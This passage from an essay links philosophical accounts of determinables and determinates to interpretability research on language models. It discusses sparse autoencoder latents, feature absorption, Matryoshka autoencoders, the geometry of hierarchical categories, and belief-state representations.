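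Latents for the lengths of individual tokens overlap in a similar way, and some tokens activate both a "medium" and a "long" latent. Some common tokens activate none of the length latents. Requisite determination still holds for these tokens because each has a specific length, and the missing latents may be a gap in the dictionary rather than in the network. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents specific to those tokens represent their lengths instead.

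### How a dictionary can cover a curve

Whether ten ranges are the network's own division of the quantity or the dictionary's is a further question. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve or surface:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents is active for every value, and their strengths vary. The group needs about as many latents as the curve has dimensions.
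- Shattering: each latent is active on its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap.
- Dilution: many latents cover each stretch, in overlapping groups that change along the curve.

To tell these apart, Bhalla and colleagues first measured how much of a curve a limited number of latents can reconstruct. They added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variation. Under capture, the explained share should level off once the number of latents matches the number of dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged across several concepts and five kinds of SAE, it levelled off only well beyond that point. They therefore conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute such curves.

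Their other measure is the statistic they used to group the latents for colour. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, then fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. With the other latents held fixed, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j promote each other's activity and negative if they suppress it. The average sign of J within a group should be close to 1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering, and in between for dilution.

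The character-count latents don't fit clearly into one of these classes. Ten latents form 45 pairs, of which nine are neighbours. If neighbours promoted each other and all other pairs suppressed each other, the average sign would be (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. Whether that counts as shattering or dilution depends on the threshold, which Bhalla and colleagues leave open. The average can also be negative when the latents overlap considerably, so it can't by itself show that they divide the quantity into exclusive ranges.

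The precision of a single latent also depends partly on how many active latents researchers allow the SAE per input. In an artificial test, Bhalla and colleagues built inputs by adding points from four of 48 known shapes. An SAE limited to about four active latents came closest to capture, while lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for Llama, the individual latents matched poorly, but the relations among values on a given curve were largely the same across SAEs.

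Gurnee and colleagues found more stability in Claude, where dictionaries of three sizes divided the count into very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line gives the division a natural starting point, which a circle such as the week doesn't have. Some latents with the same range still responded differently to the line width. The division is therefore reproducible, but the attention heads operate on the whole curve and don't seem to need it divided.

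### Temperatures and colour names

Bhalla and colleagues also steered along several curves at layer 19. For temperature, they appended ", which is" to prompts such as "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". For colour, they changed the activation for a hex code and tracked the probabilities of seven colour names. They divided each range of values into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved in small steps along straight lines between neighbouring averages. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

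The words are coarse determinates of the quantities they describe, so the results show that later layers distinguish cold from warm activations, but not whether they distinguish 61 degrees from 62. Smooth probabilities don't show whether they do, since a few overlapping detectors would also produce them, just as seven detectors, one for each day of the week, could. Testing this would require an output that depends on the exact temperature, such as a conversion to Celsius.

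### Decades, digits and single years

Most of the SAEs learned two types of latent for representing years. Some carried information about the decade, and others responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten. Together, "1980s" and "ends in 7" identify 1987, though neither does so alone. The decade is a familiar coarse determinate, a stretch of neighbouring years. "Ends in 7" groups years regardless of their distance in time, since it includes 1977 and 1987 but none of the years between them.

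Funkhouser's definition allows scattered sets such as the years that end in 7, because {1987} is a proper subset of them. But if determinates of a quantity should group similar values, only the decade qualifies. The network may just have kept traces of how people write years. Bhalla and colleagues took each activation from the last token of a sentence such as "The date is 1987". If the tokenizer splits off the final digit, a latent for that digit alone would show the same ten-year pattern.

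*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) avoids this problem by using titles that don't mention a year. The data were 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Llama 2 7B received only the creator and title, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", so any information about the date had to come from what the model had learned.

An ordinary linear probe predicts a quantity that the researcher chooses, such as the year z. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict:

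1. It finds a smooth function f₁(z) that a linear function of the activation predicts as well as possible, then a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A penalty discourages functions that bend sharply.
2. For each function, it finds the direction u along which the activations vary with it.

The estimated curve is φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + … . The most predictable function was nearly the year itself, but several others were also predictable, so the release date, like the character count, occupies more than one dimension.

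Modell rotated the first five functions at layer 16 so that each would be close to zero for most years. The rotated functions approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. This is weaker evidence for a decade level than it seems, because the rotation tends to produce functions with isolated peaks, and five such peaks spread over 70 years would be about 14 years apart even if the network treated all years alike. Keeping more functions might give narrower peaks. The rotated functions were also only moderately predictable on new titles, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44.

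To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell took 1,400 works and added 100 times φ(z) to the activation at the last token of each title, using a three-dimensional version of the curve. The model then completed a prompt about the release date. Modell measured success by the probability the model gave to years within two years of the target. The steering had some success and worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's own decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year.

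The curve therefore affects the dates the model gives. But any date within a five-year window counts as correct, so a high score wouldn't show that steering can select 1975 rather than 1976. The score does test for precision finer than a decade, since a model that could distinguish only decades would often miss the window.

### The finest represented value

Every point on a fitted curve has exact coordinates, but the value it represents may be less exact. A better criterion is that a network represents two values as different if swapping their activations, with everything else unchanged, would change what later layers do with the quantity.

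Take counts of 42, 43 and 60 in a line that holds 65 characters. They leave room for 23, 22 and 5 more, respectively.

| Characters the next word needs | After 42 | After 43 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 10 | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 23 | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

In a line of 65 characters, the network has to distinguish a count of 42 from a count of 60 whenever the next word needs between 6 and 23 characters, but it has to distinguish 42 from 43 only when the next word needs exactly 23. In a line of 50 characters, the difference between 42 and 43 matters for words that need exactly 8, which are much more common. A test that uses one line width and one next word could therefore miss a distinction that the network makes in other cases, so the criterion has to cover different line widths and next words.

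Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve bends partly because the model has to distinguish neighbouring counts. On a straight line, 150 well-separated points would require some very long vectors, and the network repeatedly rescales its activations, which removes differences in length. A curve can keep the points apart with vectors of similar length. This explains why a precise code would be curved, but it doesn't measure how precise the code is.

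Their 150 probes, one for each count, had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters after layer 1, which suggests a limit on how precisely the count can be read. If later layers read the count with normally distributed errors of that size, independent for each line, a line of 43 characters would give a higher reading than one of 42 in only 56% of comparisons, while a line of 60 would do so in more than 99%. The network may do better, because the representation becomes sharper over the next few layers and the network may read it more accurately than a probe does. Substituting average activations for 42 and 43 would remove the variation between individual lines, and might reveal a difference too small to be reliable in any one of them.

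The criterion also needs a threshold. If any effect on later layers counted, however small, almost every change in the activation would produce a new value. With a threshold, 42 may be indistinguishable from 43, 43 from 44, and so on up to 60, although 42 and 60 are clearly different. The counts then don't divide into separate groups whose members the network treats as the same. Exclusion and requisite determination therefore have no list of finest values d₁ to dₙ to apply to, even though both principles hold for the actual counts.

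Maley's notion of resolution, the smallest difference that a code can represent, fits this case better than a lowest level of determinates. The days of the week come closer to having a lowest level, since they have seven stable regions. For character counts, the resolution probably varies along the curve, since the latents' ranges widen as the count grows. The resolution for release dates is unknown. Modell's smooth functions assign a vector to every moment between 1950 and 2020, but the steering test only checked whole years, to within two years of the target.

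## General and specific categories

A quantity becomes more specific as its range of values narrows. Categories also vary in specificity. "Scarlet" is more specific than "red", which is more specific than "colour". The same is true of "poodle", "dog" and "animal", and of "Saturday", "weekend" and "day". Inheritance holds in all three chains, meaning that anything in a specific category is also in the more general ones. But inheritance also holds for conjunctions, since every red triangle is red. A network that conforms to inheritance may therefore represent either determinates or conjunctions. Searle's test is needed to tell them apart. Under this test, a specific category is a conjunction if it consists of the general category plus something independent.

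Animals are the traditional example of conjunction. In the definition of a human as a rational animal, "animal" is the genus, or general kind, and "rational" is the differentia, which marks off the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scholastics called the genus the determinable part of the definition, and philosophers later reserved the word "determinable" for a relation that isn't conjunctive. Leibniz noticed that the order of a conjunction doesn't matter, so "rational" could equally be the genus and "animal" the differentia. Some interpreters of Aristotle think that his differentiae already entail their genus, which would make "dog" more like "scarlet". Saturday seems to be the easiest case, because it is one of the two weekend days and adds nothing independent to "weekend".

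### Feature splitting

An SAE with a larger dictionary often has several specific latents where a smaller SAE has one general latent. This is called feature splitting. For example, latents for algebra and geometry may replace a latent for mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which an SAE for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L".

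After a complete split, no single latent represents the general category. A researcher looking for punctuation marks has to find a comma latent, a question-mark latent, or another specific latent. This resembles the view that a determinable is a disjunction of its determinates. The latents' vectors are less disjunctive than their activity. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that each specific latent's vector still implicitly contains the direction for punctuation marks.

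A split doesn't show that the specific categories are determinates. Whether a letter is upper or lower case is independent of which letter it is, so "starts with a capital L" is a conjunction of "starts with L" and "starts with a capital letter". SAEs can also merge independent features, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent for red triangles. The penalty on active latents is lower when one latent represents a frequent combination than when two do, however the properties are related.

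### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but is inactive on some inputs that it should cover. The example from Chanin and colleagues concerns the word "short", which starts with S:

1. The network's activation for "short" contains one direction for starting with S and another for the word itself.
2. In the most interpretable dictionary, each direction has its own latent, and both latents are active on "short".
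3. The SAE can instead have a latent for "short" whose vector contains both directions. This latent rebuilds the activation alone.
4. If the general latent were active too, the direction for S would appear twice, so the SAE does better when that latent is silent.
5. The general latent is still active on most other words with S, so it looks like a latent for starting with S.

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, have length 1, and are both present with strength 1. Two separate latents then have a total strength of 2. A merged latent of length 1 points midway between the directions and needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged one has a lower penalty.

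Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. The first was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent did not activate whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's vector contained both directions. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

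In Gemma 2 2B, they found the same pattern in an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3. Its main latent for tokens starting with S identified them with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) This latent was inactive on "short", but a latent for that word was active. The "short" latent's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

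This contribution also affected the model's answers. The prompts asked for the first letter of a word, and the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the correct letter. Setting the word latent to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the word latent's vector beforehand.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They defined its rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The rate was higher for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with fewer active latents, and it had no obvious pattern across layers. The measured rate is probably too low, because a token counts as absorbed only if the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer.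 That latent must also have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. This condition is weak, since roughly one in eight random vectors would meet it in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, so the measure relies mainly on the latent's effect on the answer.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training so that the error increases when the general latent fails to activate. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each activation several times, using only its first few latents, then a larger set that includes them, and finally the whole dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the errors from all these reconstructions.

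Suppose a general latent for female words is among the first 100 latents and a latent for the name "Lily" comes later. If the general latent is inactive on "Lily", the reconstruction from those 100 latents lacks the female component, and its error increases. The general latent therefore has to stay active, and the later one need only add what is specific to "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues had found the opposite in ordinary SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent.

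On artificial data in which each specific feature requires a more general one, the Matryoshka SAE kept the general latents active and closely recovered the true directions, while an ordinary SAE of the same size showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less similar latent vectors, but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. Absorption could still occur between latents that are always added to the nested lists together, because no reconstruction uses one without the other.

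*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses matching pursuit, a procedure that selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones did not. The procedure also suits activations in which a specific category adds something to a general one.

### Does absorption refute inheritance?

The word "short" starts with S no matter how a network represents it, so absorption can't refute inheritance as a principle about properties, but it might show that a network's representations don't follow the principle. If the latents are the network's own features, Gemma seems to represent "short" as that particular word without representing it as a word that starts with S.

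The experiments count against this conclusion. The specific latent's vector contains the direction for S, and the model's answer depends on that part of the vector. Inheritance therefore holds in the activation that the dictionary describes, even though it fails in the dictionary's pattern of activity. The linear probes also support inheritance in the activation, because Chanin and colleagues trained them on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest, and no SAE's latents matched their performance. A probe that was only an "or" of memorised words would not work on new words. Training a probe for days of the week on six days and testing it on the seventh is the same kind of test.

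Bussmann and colleagues' ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs describe activations of the same network, so a difference in absorption between them can't be a difference in what the network represents. But Matryoshka training rewards general latents for staying active, so their activity is not independent evidence that inheritance holds in the network.

Spelling is also a poor example of determination. The word "short" combines starting with S and continuing with "hort", and other words could have "hort" after a different first letter. The experiments therefore support inheritance for a conjunction. The same mechanism would probably affect "scarlet" and "red", because the penalty depends only on which features occur together, but these results don't establish how a network relates the two.

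### Perpendicular steps from general to specific

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked what vectors should represent "animal" and "mammal" at a language model's output. The model has an output vector for every token, and a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the last layer's activation. Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of tokens, and one category falls under another if its set is contained in the other's.

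The vector for "animal" is required to raise the probability of animal words without favouring some animals over others. Adding this vector, a, to the activation changes the difference between the scores of two words by a·(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the words' output vectors. This change must be zero for any two animals, so the output vectors of all animal words have the same dot product with a. By the same argument, the output vectors of all non-animal words also share one dot product with a, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero.

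A two-dimensional example with mammals and birds as the only animals meets these conditions. The vector for "animal" is (1, 0), for "mammal" (1, 1) and for "bird" (1, −1).

| Type of word | Output vector | Dot product with "animal" | With "mammal" | With "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Birds | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Everything else | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues prove that, for categories that have such vectors, the step from a general to a specific category is perpendicular to the general category's vector, and successive steps are perpendicular to one another. If the step to "mammal" weren't perpendicular to "animal", strengthening "animal" would also change the balance between mammals and other animals.

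To test this, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They selected 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. They whitened the output vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, and then estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The category's remaining words had projections onto this vector close to the predicted value, and random words had projections close to zero. The steps from general to specific categories were also close to perpendicular to the general categories' vectors. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

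In another test, they added the difference between the vectors for two general categories and measured how much the difference between words' scores changed on average.

| Vector added | Change between the two general categories | Specific pair | Change between the specific pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 |
| From fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal and food | 0.38 |
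| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete and player | −0.15 |

The averages in the last column are small, but the changes for individual word pairs had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5. A change of 1.2 multiplies the relative probability of two words by more than three, so the vector for "animal" favours some mammals over some reptiles and some reptiles over some mammals. The test adds little to the measurements of the vectors. As Park and colleagues note, these changes don't depend on the text the model has read, since the formula a·(g₁ − g₂) contains no activation.

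### How much the right angles show

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post criticising the paper, argues that such right angles are nearly unavoidable. It reports similar plots for meaningless categories and for random output vectors. Whitening pushes the vectors apart, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway.

The post illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, that have perpendicular vectors of length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". The step from "blegg" to "lant" should be perpendicular to "blegg", although both categories are invented. This is true if the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three tokens, since its dot product with a is 1/3 and so is its dot product with itself. (The post uses the sum instead, for which the step isn't perpendicular, but the average repairs the argument.)

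The example reflects a general fact about averages. For any vectors v₁ to vₙ with mean m, the dot products m·(vᵢ − m) add up to zero. If a general category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the steps to the members are perpendicular to it on average, and each is exactly perpendicular if the members have equal dot products with m. Both seven perpendicular day vectors of equal length and seven evenly spaced points on a circle with a shared component at right angles to its plane meet this condition. A right angle between "day" and the step to "Monday" therefore doesn't distinguish the seven-property reading from the combined reading.

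Park and colleagues added controls in response. In one, they replaced each general category with a random one, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If two vectors p and q are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between q − p and p is −0.71, so unrelated categories should fail the test even if the network has no hierarchy.

A better control shuffles the output vectors among the words. The right angles remained after shuffling as long as the general category's estimate included all the words of the specific one, as expected from the fact about averages. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The steps remained nearly perpendicular with real vectors, but the cosine similarity fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones. Park, replying to the post, takes this to show that the right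 angles reflect meaning as well as overlapping word lists.

This seems right, though the effect is modest. For averages of unrelated vectors, the expected cosine similarity is about −0.24 if the general category has twice as many words as the specific one, and −0.10 if it has ten times as many. The real vectors don't show this drop because words left out of the estimate for "animal" still share a component with the animal words used in it. The control therefore supports inheritance more directly than right angles. The right angles also depend on whitening, since Park and colleagues didn't find them with ordinary dot products.

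In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the arrangement without requiring the network to keep its categories separate. They use the same measure of co-occurrence, M, that Karkada and colleagues used for the months. For words in WordNet, the average M falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted M = 1.967e^(−1.235d).

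This tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under "plant" and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Swapping the two branches directly below any word leaves M unchanged, just as shifting all the months round the year did. The leading patterns are therefore contrasts between branches. With the fitted formula, the pattern in which all seven words have the same sign has a factor of about 3.5, the contrast between "plant" and "animal" branches has 2.7, and the contrasts between "flower" and "tree" and between "bird" and "fish" have 1.8 each. Broad distinctions come before narrow ones, and Nava and Wyart found this order in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

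As with the months, word counts alone can produce a component that a whole branch shares. Nava and Wyart conclude that the angles need only be close to right angles.

### Genus plus differentia

Park and colleagues' equation looks like a traditional definition, since the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular step. They suggest that SAEs should learn features for "animal" and for steps such as "mammal minus animal". Matryoshka training encourages roughly this division.

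But a sum of perpendicular vectors need not represent a conjunction of independent properties. A real differentia should be usable in other categories. "Aquatic" distinguishes some animals from others and also some plants from others, so a network that represents aquatic animals conjunctively should add a similar vector to represent aquatic plants. The gender direction in word embeddings is reusable in this way.

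In Park and colleagues' proof, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" has one dot product with mammals, another with other animals, and a dot product of zero with everything that isn't an animal. It therefore represents which kind of animal something is, and doesn't apply to anything else. The deviation for Tuesday should behave the same way relative to the shared component for being a day. Two vectors can therefore be at right angles even when the properties they represent are not logically independent.

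The pattern also does not require the categories to be mutually exclusive. A person can be both a scientist and a contestant, yet steering between these two categories gave the largest intended change in the table. Park and colleagues define a hierarchy only by which words fall under which category, so their theorem covers determinates, conjunctions and arbitrary collections, provided that the vectors exist.

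The theorem also covers only the last layer, and the method works only with names that are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the investigation to intermediate layers and longer names, such as Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. This example resembles Johnson's "Plato is a man" rather than "Red is a colour", because Babe Ruth is a person who has a property, not a more specific form of that property.

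### A region inside a space

In Funkhouser's model, a determinate is a smaller region in the same property space. If a network followed this model, activations for "red" would occupy a region of the colour surface, and activations for "scarlet" a smaller region within it. Becoming more specific would narrow the region without adding a dimension. In Park and colleagues' scheme, dividing a category into more specific ones generally adds dimensions. They show that if a model can assign any probabilities to k exclusive categories, their vectors need k − 1 dimensions. The seven days of the week would therefore need six dimensions, whereas a circle has only two.

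A right angle is again an unreliable guide. For the ideal circle of days, let the vector for "weekend" be the average of Saturday and Sunday. The difference between Saturday's vector and the weekend vector lies along the straight line joining the two days, so it is perpendicular to the weekend vector but still lies in the circle's plane. The working days give a better test. Their average points towards Wednesday and has a length of 0.36.

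| Specific day | General category | Cosine similarity of step and general vector on the circle | Prediction of Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | Weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | Working day | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | Working day | 0.32 | 0 |
| Monday, Friday | Working day | −0.51 | 0 |

These figures leave out any component that all seven days share. On the circle, Wednesday lies further than average in the direction of "working day" because it is in the middle of the region, while Monday is at the edge. Strengthening "working day" would then favour Wednesday over Monday, which Park and colleagues' definition rules out. Similarly, a central shade of red might score higher for "red" than a shade close to orange. This needn't violate inheritance, since both shades can lie inside the region for red, but a single dot product would represent that region's boundary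 poorly.

### Which categories fit which pattern

The two patterns fit different categories, although for most of them the evidence is incomplete.

| Categories | Pattern they should fit | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" and starting with S | Conjunction | The activation for the word contains the general direction, and the model uses it |
| Aquatic animal and animal | Conjunction, with a step that plants can share | The WordNet tests don't compare steps across plants and animals |
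| Dog, mammal and animal | Nested steps that apply only to animals | Steps are nearly perpendicular after whitening |
| Scarlet, red and colour | Regions of one space | Colours vary continuously in hue and lightness, but the boundaries of "scarlet" and "red" are unknown |
| Saturday, weekend and day | Regions of one cycle | "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral |

"Dog" is the hardest category to classify. It resembles a determinate of "animal" because nothing can have what distinguishes mammals from other animals without being an animal, and because kinds of animal exclude one another at a given level, as colours do. Philosophers who define species by genus and differentia would instead expect "dog" to be a conjunction of "animal" and a distinguishing property. The main difference from colours is that there is no small set of dimensions along which one kind of animal shades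 into the next, so a separate step for each kind is a reasonable code even if "dog" is a determinate of "animal".

The difference in methods may also exaggerate the contrast. Park and colleagues looked for one vector per category among the output vectors, while the studies of colours and days mostly fitted curves and surfaces to activations in earlier layers. Applying both methods to working days and weekends in the same layer would show whether the contrast comes from the categories themselves. If the differences between the vector for "working day" and the vectors for Monday and Wednesday were both perpendicular to the "working day" vector, that layer would represent even the days of the week as Park and colleagues' scheme represents animals.

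## Uncertain and missing values

Some text doesn't give a network a single day of the week to represent. "At the weekend" could mean Saturday or Sunday, "Monday or Tuesday" also leaves two days open, and "one day next week" leaves all seven. "Monday and Tuesday" usually describes two events with one day each, and a price has no day at all.

A value can be missing because the thing doesn't have one, as with the price, or because a description leaves out a value that the thing does have. The activation itself is fully specific in both cases. Requisite determination applies to the meeting, not to the network's representation of it, so a network can correctly represent that the meeting is on some day without representing which day. Exclusion likewise rules out a meeting that is wholly on Monday and wholly on Tuesday, but it allows a representation in which either day is possible.

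### Things with no determinate, or with two

Some philosophers think the principles fail even for things themselves. Besides Evan Fales's example of the imagined hen with no definite number of spots, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Armstrong's example of a sauce that is both sweet and sour. Johnson's answer to the red and blue flag, that the colours belong to different parts, doesn't work for the sauce, because every spoonful has both tastes. One could reply that sweetness and sourness are separate determinables, each with its own range of intensities. On either view, a network should be able to represent one sauce as both sweet and sour at full strength, but it would be wrong to represent a single date as both Monday and Tuesday in this way.

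Jessica Wilson (2013) uses failures of this kind to explain what it is for the world itself to be indeterminate. On her account, a state of affairs is indeterminate if it involves an object that has a determinable but, at some level, no unique determinate of it. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Gappy: the object has no determinate at that level. If the future is open, it may be settled that a sea battle will have an outcome but not which outcome.
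- Glutty: the object has too many candidates. Mount Everest overlaps many slightly different masses of rock, each with its own precise boundary, and none of these boundaries has a better claim than the others to be the mountain's.

Wilson also discusses an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another, so it has each colour only relative to a viewpoint. Similarly, a video call at 11 p.m. on Monday in London takes place on Tuesday in Tokyo, so it has two days, each relative to a place.

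A meeting that nobody has scheduled yet might be a gappy case, if the future is open. But "one day next week" can describe that meeting or one whose date is already in the organiser's diary, and a network that reads only the phrase will have the same activation for both. So we can't tell from the activations whether things can be indeterminate, as Wilson argues, or are always absolutely determinate, as Johnson assumed.

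A rival to Wilson's account, also useful for thinking about content, holds that indeterminacy means it is unsettled which of several perfectly precise states of affairs obtains. Critics object that this can't be true of quantum systems, because the Kochen–Specker theorem rules out giving all their properties definite values at once. Days don't raise this problem, so a network could represent "one day next week" either as seven precise possibilities or as having a day, without listing the possibilities.

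### Averaging days on a circle

If a network represents possibilities by weighting them, the simplest code is a weighted average of their vectors. Suppose the seven days of the week have evenly spaced vectors u₁ to u₇ on a circle of radius one, and day i has probability pᵢ. The average is then p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p₇u₇. For two equally likely days k steps apart, the average lies midway between them in angle, at a distance of cos(k × 180°/7) from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. If all seven days are equally likely, the average is at the centre.

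| Text | What has a day | What the text leaves open | Average on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One day next week" | One event | Which of seven days | Centre |
| A price | Nothing | Nothing | Centre |
| "Monday or Tuesday" | One event | Which of two days | Midway, radius 0.90 |
| "Monday and Tuesday" | Two events | Nothing | Midway, radius 0.90 |

Besides "no day" and "any day", the centre could mean a 47% chance of Monday and a 26% chance each of Thursday and Friday, since those weights also cancel out. This ambiguity arises because seven probabilities that add up to one contain six independent numbers, while a point in a plane has only two coordinates. Points away from the centre are also ambiguous. An even split between Monday and Wednesday gives the same point as a 68% chance of Tuesday with about 5% for each other day, although the even split gives Tuesday no chance.

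On the combined reading, where each day's vector is m + uᵢ, the shared component m separates "any day" from "no day". If m is at right angles to the circle and things with no day contribute nothing, the average becomes

(p₁ + … + p₇)m + p₁u₁ + … + p₇u₇.

Exclusion lets us add the probabilities of the different days, and requisite determination implies that their sum is the probability that the thing has a day at all. The strength of m would therefore represent that probability, and a delivery that may never be scheduled would lie between "one day next week" and a price, which has no day. The code would also represent "not Monday", said of a day. The other six days average to m − u₁/6, where u₁ is Monday's vector, so the point lies slightly off-centre on the side opposite Monday.

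If a network represents "Monday or Tuesday" as the average of the two days' vectors, it needs a different way to represent "Monday and Tuesday". Adding the vectors would give twice that average, so only the length would distinguish "and" from "or", and networks often rescale activations. Storing the two events in separate places would be more reliable.

Gupta and colleagues found that wording that divides the week between two days moves Llama's activation inwards along one day's radius, which is some evidence against averaging in the plane of the weekday ring. Other experiments, however, have found codes that represent several possibilities at once.

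### Probability distributions over hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first reported, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, encode probability distributions over hidden states. They trained small transformers on strings of symbols from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each move. The transformer receives only the symbols, and the most that can be inferred from them is a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far.

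One of their examples is a process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its place in the cycle is a determinable with three values. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs for a reader who doesn't know where in the cycle they started.

| Digits seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
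| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A reader who has seen nothing, one who has seen "0, 1" and one who has seen "1, 0" all make the same prediction about the next digit. But the first doesn't know the value at all, the second knows it exactly, and the third has narrowed it to two. A network's prediction of the next digit therefore can't show whether it represents a specific value. The difference matters only for later digits, which a network would predict less well if it discarded the difference.

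With three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Each distribution has its own point, unlike on the weekday circle, where different distributions can share one. The general name for this kind of shape is a simplex.

Shai and colleagues' main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces beliefs that form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the network's final activations, which had 64 entries, to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even for inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre.

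Another experiment used a process that writes two random digits followed by a third that depends on whether the two match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the beliefs closely (R² = 0.95), but distances between the predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this structure, so the researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find it.

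These networks had to track only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test how the networks update their beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that in networks trained on Mess3, the activations partway through a layer form a fractal of a different shape, and only the final activations match the beliefs.

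In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states in six ordinary language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them new. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the predictions moved towards those that the new belief implies. A random belief didn't have this effect. But the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the effect may come only from the part of the belief that determines those probabilities.

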